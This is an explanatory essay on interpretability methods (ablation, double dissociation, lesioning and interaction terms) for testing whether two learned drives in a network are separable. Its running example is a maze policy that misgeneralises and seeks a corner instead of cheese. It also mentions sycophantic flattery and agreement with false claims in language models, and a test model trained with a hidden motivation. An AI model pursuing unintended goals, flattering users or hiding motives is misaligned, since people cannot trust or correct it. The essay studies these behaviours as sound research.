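# Testing whether two learned drives in a neural network are separable: joint ablation, modularity measures and superposition

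## What it would mean for two learned drives to be separate

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning can learn more than one motivation. This training makes actions that earned reward more likely in the situations the network meets, but it does not determine which internal influences produce the behaviour or whether those influences share parts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, look for shared parts mainly by damaging a piece of the network and recording which behaviours get worse. Neuroscientists have long reasoned about brain injuries in the same way.

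Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to steer through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese, which during training always lay in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for such a task to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, then ran the network in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. It went to the cheese in some mazes, but in others it ignored the cheese and headed for the top-right corner. Because the cheese was always in or near that corner during training, a network that sought the corner would have earned nearly the same reward as one that sought the cheese. Researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning competent pursuit of an unintended goal outside the training conditions.

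In most of these mazes, the path to the cheese and the path to the corner diverge at what Mini and colleagues call a decision square. Two different mechanisms could be at work there. One group of parts might detect the cheese and push towards it, while another group pushes up and to the right whatever the maze contains. Or a single calculation might score every square, with a bonus for cheese and a bonus for nearness to the corner, so that no part of the network does either job alone. The two designs could produce the same route through every maze, but they would behave differently if part of the network were removed.

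### What hangs on the answer

If the two drives are separate, an engineer could remove the drive to seek the corner and keep the drive to find cheese working, but if they share parts, any repair to one also changes the other.

The same question comes up with sycophancy in language models, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separated agreement with a user's false claim from flattery of the user, and found that either could be turned up or down with little effect on the other. This helps developers who want to change only one of the two, but it also means that a model that no longer agrees with false claims may still flatter users.

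Whether two drives are separate also affects how well we can predict behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to fetch a coloured shape, and in many cases then trained them again on a different one. Afterwards they offered each agent pairs of objects and counted which it reached first. Agents were still drawn to the first goal's features after the second round of training. When the two goals shared a colour or a shape, agents developed a much weaker preference for the second goal's unshared feature than they otherwise would have. Predicting how strongly an agent will pursue its second goal therefore requires knowing what the first one was.

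### Drives, as opposed to behaviours

A drive, or learned motivation, is a learned internal influence that pushes behaviour towards one kind of outcome across many situations. This definition excludes one-off reactions. The LessWrong post *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* makes a similar distinction. It defines behaviour as what a model does on a given input, an intention as the model's local objective in one episode, and drives as relatively stable dispositions that underlie both.

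"Drive" is deliberately weaker than "goal". *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a goal as a representation that combines with knowledge of the world to produce rational action. It cites a classic test in which experimenters move the water in a maze and see whether a rat still goes to the old place. A rat that stops going there, after minimal training, shows evidence of a goal, while one that carries on may just have a habit. By that standard, corner-seeking looks more like a habit than a goal, since it persists when the cheese has moved. It still counts as a drive because it pushes behaviour towards one kind of outcome across many mazes.

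The number of behaviours a network shows doesn't tell us how many drives it has, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a test model that the company trained to have a single hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd behaviours, including putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. An observer with only the transcripts might have listed a dozen separate quirks. Conversely, the single label "sycophancy" covers at least two things that can change separately.

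### The parts of a network

A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can remove or alter by itself. The smallest component commonly used is a **neuron**, which takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and outputs one number, its activation. Training sets the weights.

Networks that process images, like the one in the maze, usually arrange their neurons in **channels**. Each channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations that maps where the filter's pattern occurs. Halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations at that point.

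Transformers, the design behind most language models, work on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An **attention head** moves information from some positions in the sequence to others. Heads alternate with MLP blocks, which are layers of ordinary neurons that process each position separately. Both read from and write to the **residual stream**, a running list of numbers kept for each token. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that each head or block adds its output to the stream, so any component can influence any later one. Because all the components share this stream, a transformer is awkward to divide into separate parts.

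The network's final output is a raw score, or **logit**, for each possible output. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The **logit difference** between two outputs is one logit minus the other, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At a decision square, the logit of the move towards the cheese minus the logit of the move towards the corner measures how strongly the network favours one move over the other. This difference can shrink even when the network still chooses the same move, so it can reveal changes that the move alone would not.

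A component can also be a whole layer, a set of scattered neurons, or a subspace, which is a set of directions in a layer's activation space that need not line up with individual neurons.

### Ablation, and what to put in the gap

Ablation removes a component's contribution while leaving the rest of the network alone. The **ablation effect** is the intact network's score on a behaviour minus its score after the ablation:

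E(A) = S(intact) − S(A ablated)

A positive effect means the component helped the behaviour, and a negative one means it got in the way. (Studies that score a network by its errors subtract the other way round.)

An experimenter who ablates part of a network has to replace its output with some value, because later layers need an input. There are three common choices.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. It assumes that later layers treat zero as the absence of a signal, which may be false. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both. If a channel's activation is 2 in every maze and later layers have adjusted to that constant, zeroing it can disrupt the network even though the channel carries no information about any particular maze.

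*Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs, removing only its variation. The method relies on the average being harmless and the reference set being the right one. If the component's output is always either high or low, the average may be a value that later layers have never received.

*Resample ablation* replaces an activation with the one from a different, randomly chosen input. The replacement is a value the network actually produces, but it may carry information about the other input. For example, an activation taken from a maze with cheese at the bottom left can falsely indicate that the current maze has cheese there too.

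*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that ablating a component can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes the information the component carried, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing inserts false or incoherent information. To estimate how much of a typical result is spoofing, Li and Janson replaced each component with the constant that did the least harm. On a task where the small language model GPT-2 must name the right person at the end of a sentence, this constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as resampling. All the excess damage from these usual methods is spoofing, so on this task they mostly measured something other than the loss of the component.

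A small example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a unit reads 4 when the cheese is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. Zero ablation in a right-hand maze changes nothing at all, since the unit was at 0 already. In a left-hand maze it does far more than silence the unit: it inserts the signal for "right". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. With *a* for the intact value, *m* for the midpoint between the two cases and *v* for the replacement, the dose is

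λ = (*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *m*)

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the signal that distinguishes the cases, and −1 inverts that signal. Zeroing the cheese unit gives a dose of +1 in one maze and −1 in the other. Setting it to 2, its mean over an even mix of the mazes, gives a dose of 0 in both.

Ablation results are not necessarily artefacts. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found similar patterns whether they replaced activations with zeros, mean values or counterfactual values, which are activations from a minimally altered version of the same problem. But the replacement, the score and the reference set are all part of the result, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out in its review of the field. A finding that holds under only one kind of replacement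 deserves suspicion.

### Three things "independent" can mean

*Behavioural independence* means that how strongly the network seeks cheese gives no information about how strongly it seeks the corner. One can check this from the network's outputs alone. Brown and Young's agents do not meet this condition across training histories, since an early goal can hold back a later one. This result does not show whether the trained agents store the two goals in separate places.

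*Functional independence* means that an experimenter can disrupt either drive's components and leave the other drive working. Sternberg (1999) described a general form of this idea for mental processes, called "separate modifiability", in which one factor influences part A but not part B, and another influences B but not A. This is the sense of separateness that matters for anyone hoping to remove a drive, and establishing it requires an intervention. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement lay along nearly perpendicular directions inside their models. They then steered each behaviour separately because, as they point out, the geometry alone does not show that a model uses the two directions independently.

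*Structural independence* means that the components are only weakly connected to each other. One can check this from the weights without running the network.

Two parts of a network can be sparsely connected and still not have separate functions, because a few connections can carry a lot of information. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) demonstrates this in a network with two modules of 25 neurons, densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit, and the task required them to exchange roughly one bit, whether the digits were both odd or both even. The modules specialised only weakly in their own digits even when fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections existed. The measures of specialisation, one of which used ablation, rose sharply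 only when almost no cross-connections were left.

Conversely, groups of neurons that are close together can still be functionally independent. Han and colleagues identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six large language models. Replacing those neurons' activations cut accuracy by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain, such as formal or social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Yet the neurons for the different domains were largely in the same mid-to-late layers.

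### The table to fill in

Call the candidate components for the two drives A and B. A test of functional independence then needs six ablation effects, where the small number marks the behaviour:

| What the experimenter ablates | Behaviour 1: cheese-seeking | Behaviour 2: corner-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | E₁(A) | E₂(A) |
| B alone | E₁(B) | E₂(B) |
| A and B together | E₁(A and B) | E₂(A and B) |

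The top two rows form the standard two-by-two comparison. If the drives are separate, E₁(A) and E₂(B) are large and the other two entries are near zero, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation. The bottom row shows whether the joint damage equals the sum of the separate damages. Any difference is the interaction, which can reveal a dependence that single ablations miss.

Many published experiments fill only part of the table. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026), for example, fills only the row for A. It describes finding the ten heads and MLP blocks whose ablation most reduced a model's creativity scores, then repeating the same ablations on factual questions. The experiment also included 200 randomly chosen components for comparison, which was necessary because removing almost anything from a network may do some harm.

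The entries also depend on the size of the parts being ablated. Li and Subramani ran a larger version of the comparison on six tasks and five language models, zeroing the set of parts that mattered most for each task. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own set lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set, under one of their two methods for choosing the parts. With individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Ablating the larger parts failed to separate even arithmetic from answering science questions, which are clearly different skills. A failure to find separation is therefore evidence against the particular A and B tested, but only weak evidence against the drives being separable.

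The scores in the two columns must be able to change independently, which takes some care in the maze. The network has to move somewhere at a decision square, so a perfectly clean removal of cheese-seeking will send it to the corner more often, and E₂(A) will be negative even if no part serves both drives. Scoring both drives by a single logit difference between the two moves makes this worse, because one column is then the negative of the other. A fairer design would score corner-seeking in mazes without cheese, and cheese-seeking by how much the network's choices shift when the experimenter moves the cheese.

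## Removing one component at a time: selective damage and double dissociation

Neuroscientists learned to interpret selective damage by studying people with brain injuries. A local injury, or lesion, may remove one ability and leave another intact, which helps researchers work out which abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives a well-known example from reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and made-up word but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint". Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some researchers concluded that the brain has one system for pronouncing letters by rule and another for looking up whole words.

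The same reasoning applies to a neural network, with ablation in place of injury. The argument depends on both patients, because the results from either one alone could have a simpler explanation.

### One selective deficit, and two that cross

Suppose both behaviours score 90 out of 100 in an intact maze network, and ablating component A costs cheese-seeking 50 points and corner-seeking 5. It is tempting to conclude that A belongs to a cheese drive. But finding the cheese means locating an object that moves from maze to maze, while heading for the corner may take little more than a constant push up and to the right. If the same components support both behaviours, damage will show up first in the more demanding one. Ablating some other component B would then have the same lopsided effect, as on the left of this table of invented numbers:

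| Ablated | Single dissociation: cheese | Single dissociation: corner | Double dissociation: cheese | Double dissociation: corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| B alone | 30 | 3 | 4 | 45 |

Bullinaria showed that damage can impair one behaviour before another even in a network with no division of labour. He trained a small network, with 100 hidden units, on items that followed a consistent rule and on irregular items that it had to learn one by one. When he removed connections at random, the network lost the irregular items first. It retained the items it had learned early and well the longest, and showing an item 20 times as often also protected it. A behaviour can therefore survive damage because the network learned it more thoroughly, even if no components are dedicated to that behaviour.

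Difficulty can't explain the numbers on the right. If cheese-seeking were simply more fragile, ablating B would hurt it more as well.

However, a pattern can look crossed even when both behaviours depend on one shared resource. Suppose ablating A costs 70 points of cheese-seeking and 50 of corner-seeking, while ablating B costs 10 and 30. Ablating A hurts cheese-seeking more than corner-seeking, and ablating B does the reverse. Damage to a shared resource could produce this result if corner-seeking declines early and then levels off, while cheese-seeking holds up for longer and then collapses. Ablating B would then be a milder dose of the same damage. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. It can be ruled out only if ablating A harms cheese-seeking more than ablating B does, and ablating B harms corner-seeking more than ablating A does. In this example, ablating A does more harm to both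 behaviours.

### What the inference takes for granted

Inferring separate parts from a crossed pattern of deficits requires the damage to be local. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* states this as an extra assumption, that brain damage can affect individual components or pathways and leave the rest of the system alone. Damage is easier to localize in a neural network, because the experimenter knows exactly which numbers were changed, whereas a stroke damages whatever the blocked artery supplied. But the remaining components still react to the change, and if backup components take over, the ablated component will look unimportant even though the intact network relies on it.

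An apparent double dissociation can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism that still showed apparent double dissociations, which came from the tails of a bell curve of lesion effects. If an experimenter damages such a network in a thousand random ways, some lesions will happen to hurt one behaviour more and some the other. Comparing only the most extreme case of each kind makes the two behaviours look separable. An experimenter who searches 128 channels for the best "cheese channel" and the best "corner channel" runs the same risk.

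Small networks are more likely to produce double dissociations by chance. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 units in the middle layer, measuring each unit's contribution to an output as a fraction of the total. With 30 units, many individual contributions were larger than the total because they cancelled one another out, so removing one unit could change the output drastically. Such large contributions were rare with 100 units. Two early simulations of double dissociation, from 1978 and 1988, used networks small enough to have this problem. In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater found that such double dissociations turned into single dissociations as they made their networks larger. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task requires.

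Finally, the parts that lesions reveal may differ from those an engineer would identify. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* tests this by systematically damaging a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal its modules. A double dissociation is therefore an unreliable guide to a system's parts even when separate parts exist. Researchers have argued since the 1990s over the harder question of whether one can arise in a system without separate parts.

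### Crossed deficits from one reading network

The best-known case comes from *Deep Dyslexia*, in which Plaut and Shallice (1993) trained a network to read 40 words, half of them concrete, such as "tart", and half abstract, such as "tact". Activity passed from letter units through a layer of intermediate units to units for features of meaning, and from there to units for speech sounds. The meaning units also exchanged signals with a group of "clean-up" units, which learned to adjust a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, and this was the only difference in how the design treated the two kinds of word.

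The trained network read every word correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed varying proportions of the connections in one place at a time, repeating each lesion 50 times with different random choices:

| Connections removed | Concrete words read (%) | Abstract words read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| 20% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 78.9 | 78.8 |
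| 40% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4 | 42.7 |

The results in the top and bottom rows cross over, and they also meet the test when the two rows are compared within each column. They resemble results from real patients. Bullinaria cites PW, who read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, and CAV, who read 36% and 55%.

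Plaut and Shallice explain the crossing by how much each kind of word uses the clean-up units. Concrete words have many features, so they engage these units strongly, and the clean-up can repair earlier errors. Abstract words get less of this help and depend more on the direct path from the letters. Mild damage to the clean-up connections hurts both kinds about equally. Under severe damage, most concrete words fail, but the direct path alone can still read many abstract ones. The activations fit this account, since clean-up units went close to 0 or 1 for concrete words and tended to stay near 0.5 for abstract words. However, Plaut and Shallice had expected abstract words to be better organised by meaning before the clean-up took effect, and found the opposite.

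Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used this result to challenge the assumption that the mind is a collection of self-contained modules with separate jobs. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, standard reasoning would take the crossed deficits as evidence of one module for concrete words and another for abstract words, but the network has neither.

Bullinaria replied that the dispute is mostly about the word "module". The two places that Plaut damaged do different work, and the network relies on them to different degrees for each kind of word, so damaging them should have different effects. He maintained that a large enough network without this division of labour yields only single dissociations, with one exception. The exception is that damage spread across the whole network can produce a genuine double dissociation between irregular items that were frequent in training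 and regular items that were rare.

Both sides make a valid point that matters for drives. A crossed pattern shows that two places in a network contribute differently to two behaviours, but not that either place is devoted to one of them. It is easy to overlook the size of the effects when checking only whether the pattern crosses. The lesion near the letters lowered performance by 47 points on concrete words and 75 on abstract ones, and the severe clean-up lesion lowered it by 72 and 57. Neither lesion spared either ability, so an engineer who tried to delete one ability this way would have badly damaged the other too. By the stricter standard that off-target effects should be near zero, Plaut and Shallice's network does not show a double dissociation. It is therefore a counterexample more to reasoning from relative differences than to reasoning from the loss of one ability with the other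 spared.

### Could a single process produce the pattern?

The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner made a more general objection in 1988, and returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Their framework asks which patterns of results a single underlying process could generate. Let *x* be the state of that process, and let the scores on the two behaviours be functions of it:

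S₁ = f(*x*) and S₂ = g(*x*)

If both scores rise with *x*, a change that lowers one cannot raise the other, and two ablations cannot each be the more damaging one for a different score. But the scores may not both rise with *x*. Suppose *x* sets the balance between cheese and corner in the maze. An ablation that pushes *x* too low ruins cheese-seeking, and one that pushes it too high ruins corner-seeking. The result is a perfect double dissociation, even though one variable controls both behaviours. This could happen with ablations because zeroing a unit can invert its signal.

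Dunn and Kirsner's remedy is to look for a stronger pattern called a *reversed association*. It needs at least three conditions, with the two scores moving in the same direction between some of them and in opposite directions between others. The intact network can serve as the third condition. Suppose it scores 90 on both behaviours, ablating A lowers the scores to 40 for cheese and 80 for corner, and ablating B lowers them to 80 for cheese and 45 for corner. Ablating A lowers both scores relative to the intact network, but the network without B scores higher on cheese and lower on corner than the network without A. A single underlying variable could not produce all three results if each score only ever rises or only ever falls as that variable increases.

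Kadlec and van Rooij, replying in the same journal issue as the 2003 article, accepted this framework and its conclusion that a reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes. In an ablation experiment, however, the two processes it establishes need not be two drives. The inference in the example depends on the 10 points that each ablation took from the behaviour it was supposed to spare. Had the spared scores stayed at 90 and 90, a single dial with a flat stretch in the middle would fit the data. Almost any ablation does a little general harm, so the two processes could be the dial and the overall condition of the network.

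Chater concludes more broadly that, as a general principle, double dissociation cannot reliably reveal a system's structure, and that each case must be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. Many who defend the method would accept that. In their view, the method never rested on a special rule of logic, and a crossed pattern is ordinary evidence that supports separate parts to the extent that rival explanations are less plausible. In a neural network, the experimenter can test many of these explanations by repeating and varying the damage as needed.

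### Lesions in language models

In 2026 several groups applied this approach to language models, using measures from research on *aphasia*, the loss of language through brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and drop grammatical words, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but with little content.

The broadest survey is by Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time in five models from three families, each with about a billion parameters. Four of the seven types of matrix belong to attention, where they determine which earlier words a head reads and what it copies from them, and the other three belong to the MLP blocks. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the matrix's weights to zero. The damaged models answered 20 prompts from a written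 aphasia test, and another language model checked 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms, such as dropped function words or drifting off topic.

Damage to the MLP blocks made the answers vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to wander from the prompt, while damage to attention did relatively more harm to fluency and to the sounds of words. The total amount of harm was similar, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. The contrast held up when Roll and colleagues matched lesions for total harm, and it recurred in all five models. But it was small. Across all symptom rates, the distance between the two profiles was 3.7 percentage points, rising to 8.1 when the whole matrix was zeroed. MLP blocks and attention do visibly different computations, so such a small difference suggests that most symptoms depend on both. Separate drives should produce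 a much stronger contrast, with near-zero entries.

The lesioned models' impairments also differed from the patients'. Of the models' answers, 43.4% got stuck in repetition, compared with 10.9% of those from patients and control speakers. In a subset scored by speech-language experts, 50 of 306 human texts matched a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. Labels such as "Broca-like" are therefore best read as descriptions of the text, not as claims that the model contains a counterpart to Broca's area.

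#### A dense model and a mixture of experts

Lesions might separate functions more cleanly in a model whose design already divides it into parts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* by comparing OLMo, a dense model that uses all its weights on every token, with OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of OLMoE contains 64 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token.

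Wang and colleagues trained copies of OLMoE and OLMo on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and ranked each model's units by how much they contributed to the training. A unit was an expert in OLMoE and a dimension inside an MLP block in OLMo. They then damaged the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of units for each type of aphasia in the original models, and tested the models on a text version of a clinical test scored from 0 to 100. Both intact models scored about 94, just above the cut-off of 93.8 for normal language. Damaging the selected units lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random units.

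In the dense model, scores fell at a similar rate and to a similar low level whether Broca or Wernicke units were removed. In the mixture-of-experts model, removing the Wernicke units lowered scores more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the experts give a more localised mapping from components to types of aphasia.

The experiment can't quite support this, because both curves show the same summary score, which fills only one column of the two-by-two table. Two lesions that lower a single score by different amounts may differ only in severity. Showing a crossed pattern would require at least two scores, such as one for grammar and one for meaning. The lesions are also hard to compare between the models, because 2% of the units is about 20 entire experts in OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, but scattered single dimensions in OLMo. The sample answers did differ in kind, with Broca lesions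 leaving OLMoE with little more than "Yes", but a few examples can't replace a second score.

#### Overlapping lesions

Another test of separability is to search for the lesion that best produces each deficit and check whether the two lesions share components. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a search in 11 models. The models were asked to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and a classifier trained mostly on transcripts of speakers with and without aphasia scored how Broca-like or Wernicke-like each answer was. The researchers ablated each attention head on its own, ranked the heads by the classifier's score, and then ablated them cumulatively in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above one half. Finally, they restored any heads that turned out to be unnecessary.

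They ran this search separately for the two types. Both searches succeeded in 13 combinations of model and task, and the resulting lesions shared many heads. The expected overlap between two randomly drawn sets of heads is the product of their sizes divided by *N*, the number of heads in the model. For GPT-2 XL on the sandwich task, the sets contained 146 and 188 of the model's 1,200 heads. They shared 70 heads, compared with about 23 expected by chance. Across all 13 pairs, the lesions shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance.

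Part of this overlap comes from the search method. Many heads change nothing when ablated alone, so they tie in the rankings, and both searches then add them in the same order. After excluding heads that tied in both rankings, the researchers still counted 383 shared heads, compared with 156 expected. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it also usually made the answer more Wernicke-like.

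The researchers take this overlap as a sign that the functions are entangled, and it is evidence against two separate sets of heads. But overlap alone can't establish that the functions are shared, because it may also come from heads that matter for producing any coherent text. Those heads would rank highly in any search for broken language, so they would appear in both sets even if other heads were specialised.

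#### Damage to the shared part

That distinction is clearer in Cui, Sun and colleagues' *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026). In six multilingual models, they identified weights that were important in every language and weights that mattered especially for English, Chinese or French. They zeroed the top 1% of each group in turn, then measured how well the model's internal activations predicted brain scans of 112 native speakers listening to a story in one of the three languages.

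Zeroing the shared weights lowered the accuracy of the brain activity predictions by 60.32%, far more than random damage did. It also destroyed one model's ability to predict text. Zeroing the weights for one language mainly weakened the predictions for its own native speakers. This is a three-way version of a double dissociation, but the score measures a match with brain activity and gives little direct evidence of what the models can still do.

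The result shows that two functions can dissociate even when they share most of the weights they need. English and French were each damaged most by the removal of different weights, but both also needed a common core. The same may be true in a maze, where cheese-seeking and corner-seeking both require the network to detect walls and choose legal moves. A double dissociation between A and B does not rule out a third component that serves both, and finding it would require searching outside A and B.

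### Random lesions of equal size

A random lesion shows how much harm comes from the amount of damage alone. The experimenter ablates the same number of components, chosen at random, and checks that ablating the selected set does more harm. For a fair comparison, the random components should be of the same type and from the same layers as the selected ones. Roll and colleagues found that lesions in roughly the last 30% of a model's layers had almost no effect, so a random set drawn from the whole model would include many components whose removal has little effect. Almost any set from the early layers would do more harm than that random set.

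One random lesion is not enough for comparison, since some do more harm than others by chance. *Wanted* (2003), a paper about defining dissociations in single patients, addresses the same problem in comparing a patient with a small group of healthy people, who correspond to the random lesions here. It warns against treating the average and spread of a small group as exact, and recommends statistics that allow for the uncertainty. The quantity to test is the difference between a lesion's effects on the two behaviours, because a significant effect on one and no significant effect on the other doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

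If removing the chosen components does more damage than removing random ones, this shows only that the chosen components are important, and components that are important for everything would give the same result. A stricter test compares set A with another set whose removal reduces the network's overall performance by the same amount. If most of the loss from removing A is in cheese-seeking, the excess over the other set's effect on cheese-seeking is specific to that drive.

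### Graded damage

A component can be damaged in steps, by zeroing a growing share of its weights or by moving its activation part of the way to the replacement value. This gives a curve instead of a single result. Testing only one level of damage can mislead in either direction. Plaut and Shallice's network showed no difference between concrete and abstract words at 20% damage to the clean-up connections, but a 14-point difference at 70%. When Roll and colleagues moved to larger models, with 7 billion parameters, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so they had to damage several layers at once.

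Graded damage also allows a direct test for the resource artefact, because the experimenter can compare lesions that do equal harm to one behaviour. Plaut and Shallice's network could still read 52.7% of concrete words after losing 20% of the connections from the letters, and 57.2% after losing 40% of the connections to the clean-up units. Although the two lesions did nearly equal harm to concrete words, the scores on abstract words were 25.4% and 61.8%. If both lesions had reduced one common resource, these scores should have been close too. The gap of 36 points rules that out, even though neither lesion left either kind of word intact. Plotting one behaviour against the other, with a point for each strength of damage, shows whether lesions to A and B follow one curve or two.

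### Choosing on one set and testing on another

In a search over many components, some will always appear to have the desired effect, partly by luck. The usual protection is to choose A and B using one set of inputs and measure the ablation effects on a separate set.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tuned lesions to produce a Broca-like or Wernicke-like answer to one prompt, and the classifier labelled the resulting answers as the intended type. When the lesioned models answered other prompts, only 1 of 184 scored answers showed that type. The models were still impaired, getting a median of 4 out of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 before the lesions. So the search had found heads that matter for language in general, in combinations that happened to make one answer resemble one type of aphasia. This also changes how to interpret the overlap between the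 Broca and Wernicke lesions, since it is doubtful that either set is named accurately.

For the maze, this means choosing channels using some mazes and testing them in others with different walls and cheese positions. A channel that carries a drive should keep its effect in the new mazes, because a drive by definition works across many situations.

### Networks in unfamiliar states

Ablation puts a network in a state that never occurred in training, so its behaviour there might reveal little about how it normally works. If a radio whistles after a wire is pulled out, that does not show that the wire's job was to suppress whistling. Roll and colleagues therefore describe their lesions as a stress test of the model, not as a measure of what each component does when the model is intact. They got very similar results when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero. This makes it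 less likely that the choice of zero caused the results, although a matrix filled with one average value is also an unfamiliar state.

A double dissociation is partly protected against this objection. If unfamiliar activations disrupted the whole network, both behaviours should get worse, and random lesions of the same size should have the same effect. General disruption would not easily explain why one ablation removes cheese-seeking but leaves corner-seeking intact, while another does the reverse. Spoofing could still affect only one behaviour, for example by introducing a false signal about where the cheese is. Even then, the experiment would show that cheese-seeking depends on the channel carrying that signal and corner-seeking does not, although the measured size of the effect would be wrong.

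## Removing two components together: the interaction term

Single ablations do not show whether one component would take over part of another's job, or whether the two depend on each other. To find out, an experimenter ablates both at once and calculates the **interaction**:

I(A,B) = E(AB) − E(A) − E(B)

Here E is the ablation effect on one behaviour, and AB stands for ablating A and B together. In terms of the raw scores,

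I(A,B) = S(A ablated) + S(B ablated) − S(both ablated) − S(intact)

so measuring one interaction takes four runs over the same set of inputs.

E(AB) − E(A) is the further loss from ablating B in a network that has already lost A. Subtracting E(B), the effect of ablating B alone, gives the interaction. The interaction therefore measures how much more B matters once A is gone and, because the formula is symmetric, how much more A matters once B is gone.

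### Positive, negative and zero

If ablating either of two channels lowers the maze network's cheese-seeking by 5 points, and ablating both lowers it by 60, the interaction is +50. Either channel alone can mask the loss of the other, because their work overlaps or because one acts as a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, removing eleven backup heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive.

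Now suppose that A detects the cheese and B turns A's signal into a push towards one move. Ablating either lowers the score by 50 points, and ablating both also lowers it by 50, so the interaction is −50. Without A, B has no signal to pass on, so removing B as well makes no difference. The numbers would be the same if A and B both fed a third component that needs both signals to work. A floor on the score can also make the interaction negative. If the intact network scores 90 and random moves would score 30, two ablations that each lower the score by 40 points cannot lower it by 80 together.

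An interaction of zero means that each component has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

These readings assume that both components help. Suppose instead that B relies on a signal from A and pushes away from the cheese, so that ablating B alone gains 20 points. Once A is gone, ablating B gains nothing. B's effect has risen from −20 to 0, so the interaction is +20, even though B depends on A and neither backs up the other. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found positive interactions of this kind in GPT-2 between heads that favour a wrong name and the heads they depend on. Interpreting the sign of an interaction therefore requires knowing the two single effects.

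### More than two components

Suppose three channels can each do a job alone. Ablating any one of them costs nothing, and neither does ablating any two, but ablating all three costs 60 points. Every pairwise interaction is zero, and the loss appears only in a three-way term:

I(A,B,C) = E(ABC) − E(AB) − E(AC) − E(BC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

The calculation uses the inclusion-exclusion principle. It starts from the largest set, subtracts the sets with one component fewer, adds back the sets with two fewer, and so on. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating any set equals the sum of the single effects of its components plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Three components therefore give three single effects, three pairwise terms and one three-way term.

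The number of terms is a problem because there is one for each non-empty subset of components, and a set of *n* components has 2ⁿ − 1 such subsets. Ten components have 1,023. The 128 channels halfway through the maze network have 8,128 pairs, 341,376 triples and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ subsets in all.

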